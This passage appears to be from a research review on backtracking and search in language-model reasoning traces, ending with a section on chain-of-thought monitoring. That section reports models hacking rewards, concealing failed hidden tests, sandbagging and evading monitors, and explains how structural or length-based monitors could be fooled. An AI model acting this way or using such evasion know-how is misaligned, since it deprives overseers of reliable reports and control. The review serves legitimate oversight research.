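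Much about backtracking remains unexplained. The direction is active through much of an ordinary trace, including long stretches without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. Adding the vector induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that add up. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" noticeably more common while the text stayed coherent, although the vector had a much larger effect. Perhaps the model reacts to any sign that something has gone wrong, but nobody has tested that here.

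### What the base model already knows

If training only has to connect an existing signal to a new response, it should be possible to get reasoning behaviour out of a base model by steering it at the right moments. Venhoff's group tried this in a later study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). The researchers built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two would write different tokens, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. The researchers then add the matching steering vector to the base model. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this closes:

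gap closed = (hybrid − base model) ÷ (reasoning model − base model)

The table gives MATH-500 results for four of the nine pairs. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of models trained from base models using only reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
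| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, the hybrids did worse than the base model.

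The last row seems to conflict with the argument of Ward and colleagues, who studied the same model and concluded that it had repurposed what its base model had already learned. The two results could both hold if the base model supplies the signal and distillation has to create the response to it. Ward and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since neither of their vectors made the base model backtrack. Alternatively, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their later study may not have found good vectors for the distilled models.

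The result suggests that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use behaviours already available from pretraining. This agrees with the Countdown experiments, where a model's gains from reinforcement learning depended on whether it already knew how to backtrack. However, the hybrids get a lot of help from the reasoning model, which decides where to intervene. Their accuracy also reflects every kind of reasoning step, so it does not isolate the effect of backtracking.

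### Features before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched the same distilled Llama model for features that affect the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the activations of this model and its base model after layer 15. For each feature, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if the feature were switched off:

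contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

They averaged this over 620 traces that stopped just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

Many of the features that raise the probability of "wait" were active on "wait" and "but", and strengthening them often made the model write only "WaitWait". Troitskii and colleagues think these features simply help produce the word. The features that lower the probability were more varied. On a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100, strengthening one of them made the model write that it should go back to the beginning and try another approach. Others made it express uncertainty or bring up unrelated facts. This suggests that part of the choice before a "wait" is between reconsidering and another move, such as restarting or finishing.

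The examples of steered text all come from that one problem. The researchers also steered four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. All four features made the traces 21% to 45% longer, but the extra reconsidering, or at least the extra text of that kind, did not help. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth, which promotes "wait".

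*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tracked features in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger ordinary model, through 146 passages in which it went off topic and then corrected itself. Activation of features related to admitting mistakes stayed low while the text was off topic, began to rise shortly before a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and peaked just after it. A separate set of features was active throughout the off-topic text and declined as the correction approached. This order is consistent with the network detecting a problem before it starts the correction, but timing alone does not show that one set of features drives the other.

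### Confidence as a trigger

One possibility is that the network detects low confidence. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and an R1-distilled Qwen). At each point where a model proposed an answer and could have stopped, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model predicted would come next. They then subtracted the average activations at low-confidence points from those at high-confidence points to get a confidence direction.

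The researchers then went back to the original traces, without the added sentence, and steered the last token of each proposal. Lowering confidence made "wait", "but" or a similar word 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to come next, and raising it made such words 22 to 34 points less likely. Steering along a direction computed from the difference between final and earlier proposals worked about equally well, but it hardly changed the confidence the models reported, and the direction was almost at right angles to the confidence direction. Confidence therefore seems to be one input to the decision to go on, and distinct from the decision itself.

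The effect lasts beyond a single word. When the researchers kept steering after a proposal in the middle of a trace, raising confidence removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, while lowering it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. Steering from the beginning shortened traces by 8% to 20% but risked a larger loss of accuracy. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

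These experiments show that confidence can control backtracking, but Cheng and colleagues caution that models may not normally rely on it to the same extent. Without steering, activity along the direction correlated with whether Olmo and Qwen 3 stopped after a proposal, but not with whether the distilled model did. Some traces also end with the model settling on an answer because it has already spent so long on the problem.

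In the same study, about 87% of the traces proposed only one distinct answer, though they typically proposed it five to nine times. So most of the "backtracking" that the confidence direction controls is a model rechecking the same answer. The models may also have tried and dropped other options while working towards that answer, but the study did not count these. DPLL has no equivalent to this rechecking, because a solution that satisfies every clause does not need to be reopened.

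### Knowing when to go back and knowing where

All these studies concern something that makes backtracking more or less likely. A search also needs a record of the options that remain. Suppose the model working on the six-clause formula has just failed with a, b and x true. An internal signal of doubt could make it write "wait", but that signal would not encode that x false is still untried, or that b had nothing to do with the failure. Steering experiments mostly measure how often a model reconsiders and seldom check which earlier partial solution it returns to, so even a full explanation of what triggers backtracking would leave most of the algorithm unexplained.

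A model trained on written searches is a better place to look for the rest, because a program can track the state at every step. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built such a model for ChainSearch, a version of Countdown with six numbers and a three-digit target. Each trace lists the numbers still available after every operation and marks a return with BACK followed by an earlier list. The model has only 3 million parameters and four layers. The researchers trained it first on almost 7 million random explorations and then on about 808,000 traces from a modified A* search. It solved 71% of new problems.

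Because A* chooses among all its open paths, its traces sometimes return to a branch they had left. In one trace, the numbers are 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50 and the target is 202. The trace computes 8 × 25 = 200 and goes back, tries 6 × 25 and 6 × 50, then computes 8 × 25 again and adds 2. To imitate this well, a model has to return to an abandoned branch at the right time, which it could do by keeping an internal list of open branches. Nwadike and colleagues did not look for such a list, and they state that they do not assume the model runs A* internally or stores alternative states.

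Probes could predict from the model's activations whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final answer would be correct. Their predictions about the final answer beat chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. If the same holds for larger models, their activations often indicate that an answer will be wrong before they give it.

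Steering along these directions did not make the model better at the game. The researchers tried vectors from probes, from differences of averages, and from direct training to make correct answers more likely. They varied the steering strength, the position in the trace, and the part of the network. In one comparison on 256 problems, the directly trained vectors corrected five wrong answers but made three correct answers wrong. Vectors from probes, applied to all the attention heads they covered, corrected three and made seven wrong. A small benefit could go undetected in samples of this size, but there was clearly no large one.

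Steering changed how often BACK markers appeared, but there was no consistent sign of better reasoning. Adding a signal for "the target is still reachable" would not necessarily improve reasoning, because it neither makes the target reachable nor picks out the next move. If the network uses the signal to decide when to go back, steering should change the number of BACK markers in a predictable way. But the signal might be a by-product that the network never uses, or the network might use it in a way that adding a fixed direction cannot imitate.

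BACK does not always mark a dead end. A* can leave a workable branch because another one scores better. The paper's own example of a dead end is workable. The available numbers are 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, and the target is 425, which can be reached with 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425.

### Changing an answer without words

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in its activations without writing a trace. Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers up to 30 times before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its output layers can turn the activations into an answer after any pass. Researchers can therefore see which answer is most probable after each pass without using a probe.

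The study used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first favours "fish" and later switches to the correct "echinoderm". The 32% of cases with such a reversal were 34% more accurate than the rest. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points, but a relative difference is more plausible. About 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, so a relative difference implies roughly 39% accuracy in the remaining cases. A difference of 34 percentage points would imply about 18%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

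In 72% of the reversals, Huginn gave up the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Chance alone would give one in three, since each question has three wrong options. Huginn's answers also took 54% more steps to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. It seems to start with a superficial match and improve on it, although nearly half of the reversals ended on another wrong answer. The higher accuracy does not prove that reversing helps, because the questions that cause reversals may differ from the others.

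"Change of leading answer" describes this result better than "backtracking" does. The model has all four options from the start and never builds a partial solution that it could return to. It also doesn't need to reject any option, because a gradual shift in the evidence would produce the same crossing of probabilities. To show backtracking, a study would need problems with several choices that depend on one another, and evidence that the network restores an earlier combination of those choices.

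Some researchers make the stronger claim that other latent reasoning models run a breadth-first search internally, following several paths at once. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two such models, Coconut and CODI, on the logic problems behind this claim. Each model normally takes six wordless steps before it answers, but on these problems it almost always gave the same answer when all six were removed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained a single model to answer with or without the steps, so that the training data was the same, and the two ways of answering were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The models could still search while reading the question, but they don't solve these problems in the wordless steps.

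On arithmetic word problems, the steps did matter, and their content was often readable. In a problem about a person who does three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, the most likely values at successive steps included 30, 40 and 70, which form a chain of intermediate results with no sign of alternatives.

### What finding a whole algorithm looks like

In small networks, researchers have gone much further than finding a switch. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of trees that were not in its training data.

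The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer attaches to each node the name of the node above it, and each later layer uses this to move one step towards the root. If the path is r, p, q, g and the goal is g, layer 2 finds q, layer 3 finds p and layer 4 finds r, so the network can output p as the step after r. Six layers are enough for five steps. For longer paths, the network works out other pieces of the route at the same time, stores them at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins the pieces where they overlap. When this is not enough, it uses a rule of thumb and is more likely to choose children that are not the end of a branch.

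Brinkmann and colleagues tested this description by swapping parts of the computation. If layer 3 finds the node two steps above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the result. They made such swaps for each layer, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Random interference would have destroyed that performance. No study of backtracking in a reasoning model includes a test this specific, because none describes the algorithm precisely enough to predict which swaps should be harmless.

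The task can be solved without backtracking, however. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so a network that uses backward chaining, starting from the goal, has only one path to follow and never reaches a dead end.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer network to name the next node on the way from a start to a goal, in graphs where a node can have several parents. For each node, the network keeps a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. If the set for node 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, the network adds 5 to the set for 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so a few layers cover long paths. The researchers reconstructed this method by disturbing individual attention links across 2,000 graphs and seeing which ones mattered. The method accounted for almost all examples in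 the trained network and none in an untrained one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same doubling in a proof, which splits a path of up to 2r steps into two pieces of at most r steps that the network already has in memory.

This method does not need backtracking either, because the network expands all the nodes at once and ignores those that lead nowhere. It suits a transformer, which processes every position in parallel, and shows that a network can solve a search problem without doing anything like depth-first search. But with the number of layers fixed, fewer training runs succeeded as Saparov and colleagues made the graphs larger, and bigger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Letting the network write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but the network still had difficulty with larger graphs.

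The clearest case of internal backtracking comes from a network that plays Sokoban, not from a language model. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no examples of search. For each square, probes could read from the network's activations the direction in which it would later push a box. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend these routes from both ends, drop a promising route that was blocked, and form a longer one. When they altered the routes inside the network, its moves changed to match.

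Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has separate grids of activations for each direction of movement, and a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave it in that direction. Fixed patterns of weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry backwards along the route. This erases its last few steps so that an alternative can replace them. Removing what 59 of these route grids had stored from earlier moves cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other grids. The researchers also used their account to strengthen the weights that extend routes, which let the network solve a 40×40 puzzle although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

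This fits the term "backtracking" much better than Huginn's changes of answer do. The network forms a partial plan, an obstacle shows that the plan is bad, and the network removes the last steps while keeping the earlier ones. It still isn't depth-first search, because the network develops several routes in parallel and keeps the strongest. The negative values are a simple local record of where a route failed, which is much less than a list of failed plans.

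### Looking for the list in a large model

None of these studies reports a stored list of open or failed branches in a large reasoning model. This is only weak evidence that no such list exists, because the steering studies were not designed to find one. But without evidence of a list, finding a direction that triggers "wait" does not establish which procedure the model follows, since the direction is compatible with depth-first search, random retries, and repeated rechecking of the same answer.

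The model might not keep a separate internal list of what it has tried. The transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand has no such list and reads its current assignment from the trace. A trained model could likewise look back through its text, but it would then lose track of what it had tried whenever that lookup failed. *ARBOR* found that Qwen3-8B returned to branches it had closed, usually without reconsidering why it had closed them. This would happen if the model had a backtracking switch but no reliable record, or if it stored a list that contained errors.

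An experiment like the swaps in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees could tell these possibilities apart. It would use two traces on the six-clause formula that both have a and b true and end with "let me go back", one just after the model has failed with x true and the other just after it has failed with x false. A researcher could copy the activations at the last few tokens from one trace into the other and see which value of x the model tries next. If it tries the value that was still untried in the trace the activations came from, the network had stored the state of the search in those activations. If it still tries the value left untried in its own text, it is probably reading the state of the search from that text.

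## Whether search structure helps detect errors and misbehaviour

To detect wrong answers or misbehaviour, a monitor that reads reasoning traces needs a feature of the text that tends to accompany them. Misbehaviour here includes cheating on a test or pretending to be less capable. Such a feature can be useful even if the network doesn't work the way the text suggests, so the monitor may not need an internal record of open and failed branches, which researchers have not found in a large reasoning model. Several studies have tested search structure as a sign of wrong answers, but the case for using it to detect misbehaviour still rests almost entirely on argument.

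Even for detecting wrong answers, a structural signal has to outperform two simpler ones, trace length and problem difficulty. Hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so a monitor that seems to detect bad reasoning may only be detecting hard problems.

### Right and wrong traces on the same formula

In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing traces on the same SAT formula. They tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and focused on difficulty levels where a model was right 30% to 90% of the time. For satisfiable formulas, a program sorted every sentence into one of six roles: planning, assignment (giving variables values), verification (checking clauses), backtracking (rejecting an assumption or returning to an earlier branch), finalization (moving to the answer) and other. Because the program matches word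 patterns, the roles are evidence from a trace's wording more than a reconstruction of its search tree.

The main comparison covers 105 cases in which Llama3-8B was wrong and Qwen3-14B was right. Llama's traces were about half as long as Qwen's, spent more of their sentences on verification, and returned more often to a recent pattern of roles. They also turned to the answer earlier, 77% of the way through instead of 90%. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse". However, the pattern could reflect differences in how the two models write. A stricter comparison uses right and wrong traces by the same model on the same formula. In each table cell, the wrong traces come first.

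| Wrong traces | Correct traces | Backtracking sentences | Verification sentences | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 4%, 2% | 61%, 49% | 0.56, 0.45 |
| OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B | 3%, 2% | 74%, 49% | 0.63, 0.45 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | 3.9%, 2.1% | 59.7%, 62.7% | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 1.8%, 0.6% | 63.4%, 65.6% | 0.55, 0.58 |
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-13B | 3.2%, 0.9% | 72.8%, 79.9% | 0.64, 0.74 |

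Within a single model, verification and cycling are slightly less common in wrong traces, the reverse of the main result. Only backtracking is more common in wrong traces in every row. Difficulty can't explain this, and neither can length in the two Llama models, whose right and wrong traces differ by less than one sentence on average. Backtracking therefore gives a monitor some additional information, but not much. A wrong Llama3-8B trace has about 1.6 backtracking sentences out of 41, and a correct one has about 0.8.

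Sourav and Balwani also built an early warning from these features. It flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's, with no typical lead. The paper does not report what share of correct traces it flagged. Without that figure, the 80% can't be interpreted, because a monitor that flagged every trace would catch all the wrong ones. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge this and add that a proper test should include simple baselines such as length.

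On unsatisfiable formulas, Llama and OLMo models often kept checking candidate assignments when they needed to rule out all of them. When researchers re-prompted Llama3-70B to split into cases and look for contradictions, its accuracy on one set of these formulas rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. Simply asking it to try again gave 10.0%. This suggests that knowing which procedure a trace follows can help repair it. But the new prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, and the researchers checked only the verdict, so some of the gain may come from the model being more likely to answer "unsatisfiable".

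### Trees and graphs as predictors

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turned reasoning traces into trees and trained a neural network to tell right answers from wrong ones using the trees. To build a tree, DeepSeek-V3 first sketches the main steps of the trace. A program then cuts the trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to a step of the sketch. A piece that belongs to the same step as the previous piece, or to an earlier step, starts a new branch. Each node is therefore a passage of text rather than a partial solution.

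The training and test data for each benchmark contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, predictions based on the tree were between 0.05 and 15.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on trace length alone. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 75.9% with the tree and 63.0% with length on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, but 81.80% and 81.75% on programming problems. Structure therefore adds information beyond length here, but it may reflect the difficulty of a question more than the correctness of the answer, because the right and wrong answers did not come from matched questions.

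*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a graph, in which one step can depend on several earlier ones. A small Llama model classifies how each pair of steps is related, for example whether the later step follows from the earlier one or repeats it. The predictor receives this graph without the text. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether an answer to a graduate-level science question was right.

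| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, each test used 100 traces, so the graph's lead over the tree is about two traces. The proportion of right answers also differed between models, which makes accuracy hard to compare. The graph scored 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5 on macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight and is about 50 for coin-flipping. Predictors trained on one model's traces often did worse on another's. The predictor trained on traces from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 45.8 on MiMo's, no better than chance.

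Choosing among several answers to the same question is a fairer test because it holds difficulty fixed. Jiang and colleagues drew ten answers to each of a set of hard programming problems. For a distilled DeepSeek model, selecting by tree was right 61.5% of the time and selecting the shortest answer 56.9%. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 52.6% and 47.4%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 65 and 57 problems, which would mean a gain of three problems for each model. Banfi and colleagues drew five answers per question on MMLU-Pro. Selecting by graph was right 54.5% of the time, against 43.2% for an average answer and at most 51.6% for any rival method used alone, including length. Structure therefore probably carries a modest amount of information beyond length and difficulty. Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction, which also compares traces on the same question, supports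 this conclusion.

However, search structure misses most errors within individual steps. Banfi and colleagues' graphs identified about two-thirds of redundant steps but only about 8% of steps that contained an error, such as a wrong calculation. The structure of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempt at a ten-variable formula would have looked normal, because the mistake that made it fail was a misread clause.

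### Checking every step

A solver can find errors of this kind. In Hu, Yang and colleagues' *LogicTrack* (2026), a model must write each step in a fixed form that lists the premises, any linking assumption and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into logical notation, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows by testing whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. When a step scores too low, the system makes the model rewrite it.

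Without this feedback, GPT-4o-mini answered 70.7% of problems correctly across eight benchmarks, but only 21.5% had both a correct answer and a fully verified trace. With it, the figures rose to 78.5% and 46.6%. The increase in correct answers with fully verified traces is partly a result of the method, because the same solver selects the steps and scores them. The other six models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 points in accuracy.

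Hu and colleagues did not test the audit as a detector of wrong answers, but their figures show how well it could do at best. A monitor that flagged every GPT-4o-mini trace with an unverified step would raise false alarms on 49.2% of all traces, since those traces reached right answers. Only 29.3% of answers were wrong, so at least 63% of the alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every wrong answer. An unverified step may still be valid, because the solver may be unable to decide or the translation may have failed.

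On a SAT formula, a program can check the reasoning without translating it first. It can compare "this clause forces 5 to be true" with the current values and find R1's misreading. This check identifies the faulty line directly, so it doesn't rely on the trace's length or the problem's difficulty. It is most useful when a model concludes that a formula is unsatisfiable, because there is then no assignment to check.

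### Why people monitor traces for misbehaviour

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the case for having an automated system read traces and flag suspicious ones. Models that cheat, for example, have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their traces. The paper's main argument is that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. Within one pass, a transformer moves information only from earlier layers to later ones, so to use a late result in a new round of computation, it has to write the result down and read it back. A model that needs such a chain to plan something harmful must therefore write part of that chain in its trace. Models also tend to reason aloud when they don't need to, and training that rewards only the outcome puts little pressure on the trace to look harmless.

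A written search is one of these chains, since each step depends on the state left by the previous steps. The argument is therefore strongest when a harmful plan requires search, such as looking for a way past several safeguards. Consistent with this, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) in their traces in complex tasks where it takes exploration and many steps, but frequently don't when the exploit is simple.

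The argument guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the trace. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the incriminating part may stay inside the network, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning. A trace can also describe misbehaviour in innocent terms. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes one case in which a model openly plans a cover story, and another in which the trace presents the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A monitor looking for an admission would find none in the second case.

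### Recent measurements

Korbak and colleagues warned that changes in training could make traces less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards exploited the flaw in at least 59% of programming tasks and at least 93% of the other tasks. The paper scored monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they caught by the share of good cases they passed. The best score was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. Some traces on programming tasks shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A monitor of search structure could detect that change, although a check of trace length would also detect it.

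Training can also make misbehaviour easier to detect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started from a model that had learned to pass the visible tests of programming problems and conceal its failures on hidden ones. A monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases. They then trained the model with a reward for traces that made its own output more predictable than other traces for the same prompt did. The monitor then caught 37.4%, while its false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write equally long traces without this reward raised detection only to 3.9%, so longer traces alone do not explain the improvement.

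OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its traces better and puts less incriminating information in them. When told to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Most of these findings come from tests that included such instructions. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so shorter traces don't account for the decline.

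Forkast attributes the less readable traces to an architecture with "recurrent depth", which would let more reasoning happen between written tokens. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied two much smaller models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, and found little change in monitorability when the number of passes increased from four to eight. Monitorability fell on several tasks when the models were told to hide their reasoning.

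OpenAI measures how far a trace "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. This measure does not cover whether the search in the trace is complete or whether its steps follow logically. A trace could therefore score worse on it and still show a gap in its search.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad traces but also flags 5% of good ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on false alarms. Out of 100,000 traces:

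| | Bad traces | Good traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. Catching every bad trace would raise this only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.09% of good traces. At the rates Anwar and colleagues measured after training, 37.4% and 3.9%, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Wrong answers are an easier target because they are common. If 30% of answers were wrong, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

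Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can still use a monitor with many false alarms when having the model produce another answer takes few resources. In the example, the developer would replace about one answer in 20. Investigating each alarm by hand would take far more work.

Two monitors can also do much better than one if they make different mistakes. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the first, and their errors were independent, about 24% of the traces that both flagged would be bad, though they would both flag only 81% of the bad ones. This may be the best practical argument for using structure, because a monitor based on it could make different mistakes from one that looks for suspicious wording. Banfi and colleagues found something similar for wrong answers, where their graph's scores correlated only weakly with the model's uncertainty about its own words,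 and combining the two raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.1%.

### A known algorithm as a baseline

If researchers knew which algorithm a trace was meant to follow, a program could flag lines that break the algorithm's rules, such as closing a branch without finding a contradiction, even if every sentence seems harmless. The program would not need a list of the ways a model might misbehave.

At present, honest traces break the rules far too often for a broken rule to be a useful sign of misbehaviour. In 30% of ARBOR's ordinary traces, the model rejected a workable hypothesis for a false reason, which is six times the false-alarm rate in the example. Jiang and colleagues expect structural diagnosis to become less useful as models reason in a more orderly way. That may be true for finding errors, but it seems more likely to become more useful for detecting misbehaviour, because a broken rule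 is stronger evidence when honest traces rarely contain one.

Normal search structure also depends on the task and the model. Jiang and colleagues could use their trees to identify which of two benchmarks a trace came from 84% of the time, and to distinguish a distilled DeepSeek model from Grok 3 Mini 93% of the time. A developer could calibrate a separate baseline for each model and task, as Sourav and Balwani did with each model's own correct traces. This works for routine tasks with many past traces, but it helps much less when a model does something new, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

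The developers of many leading models publish only summaries of the traces, so independent auditors would also need access to the full text to run structural checks. The developers have that text. OpenAI, for example, monitors complete traces of Astra and similar models during internal use and could run the same checks on them.

Both training and the prompt can change how a trace looks. On OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its trace, Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Forkast. In one test, telling a model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its trace disproportionately, according to the system card as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A monitor that relied on word counts or typical tree shapes would therefore be easy to mislead. Checking whether each branch closes on a real contradiction is more robust,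 because changing the style does not make a false step valid. But a model could also write a flawless search that has nothing to do with its answer, just as some maze-solving models wrote invalid searches unrelated to theirs. A structural monitor therefore needs regular tests of whether editing the search changes the answer, and of which parts matter, since models may write deep branches and then mostly ignore them.

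The hardest objection is that a sound search can serve a bad goal. A model could go through every way of fooling a grader, reject each one that fails and choose the one that works, all without making an error in the search. The structure of the search can't show that the goal is bad, but it may show a monitor where to look, because every search needs a test for success. If a trace stops when the visible tests pass instead of when the program is correct, the stopping condition reveals that the goal was to pass those tests, though someone still has to read that condition and judge it.

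### The experiment nobody has run

A literature search found no study that tests whether the search structure of reasoning traces can signal reward hacking, deception or deliberate underperformance. The closest study it found, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), detects reward hacking from the model's activations while it writes.

SAT would be a good task for testing deliberate underperformance. Researchers could give a model satisfiable formulas and a reason to fail, such as a warning that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use. They would then compare its traces with those from honest failures, which they could produce at about the same rate by using slightly harder formulas. They need this comparison because dropping the branch that contains the solution, the most obvious sign of sabotage, can also be an honest mistake, as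 it was for R1.

A single trace might not be enough to tell honest misreadings from deliberate underperformance, but many traces could be. Honest misreadings should fall on dead branches as well as on the one with the solution, as R1's did. A model that underperforms on purpose has to make mistakes that lose the answer. Researchers could therefore compare how often false rejections remove the solution in honest traces and in deliberately underperforming ones. Even in honest traces, this probably won't happen purely at random, because dead branches often reach a real contradiction before the model has a chance to make a mistake.

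To test for reward hacking, the researchers could leave the answers to some puzzles in a file that the model can open. A model that copies an answer may present a solution from a part of the tree its trace never entered, or reach it after unusually few dead ends. Lucky guesses look similar, so the comparison should include honest traces that found the solution early. In both experiments, the researchers should use the model's actions and the experimental conditions to label the bad cases, not its trace.

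Researchers would then compare a monitor that reads the text, a simple length check, and each of these combined with a measure of search structure, all at the same false-alarm rate. Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of data, since even 10,000 honest traces would produce only about ten false alarms. If adding structure caught more bad traces, they should repeat the test with a model that has been told about the structural monitor, and then with one trained to evade it.

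## Whether search structure helps forecast what models can solve

Researchers could use a known search algorithm to predict which problems a model can solve before it writes a trace, whereas a monitor compares the trace with the algorithm afterward. The worked example made this kind of prediction from token counts for DPLL and conflict learning. If researchers also knew how often a model loses track of a branch, they could estimate how deep a search it can complete.

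### A searcher that loses branches

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, express this last idea as a formula. They consider a tree in which every choice has two options and the solutions lie d levels down. A systematic depth-first search always finds a solution if it has enough time. A "wandering" searcher sometimes skips an option and everything below it.

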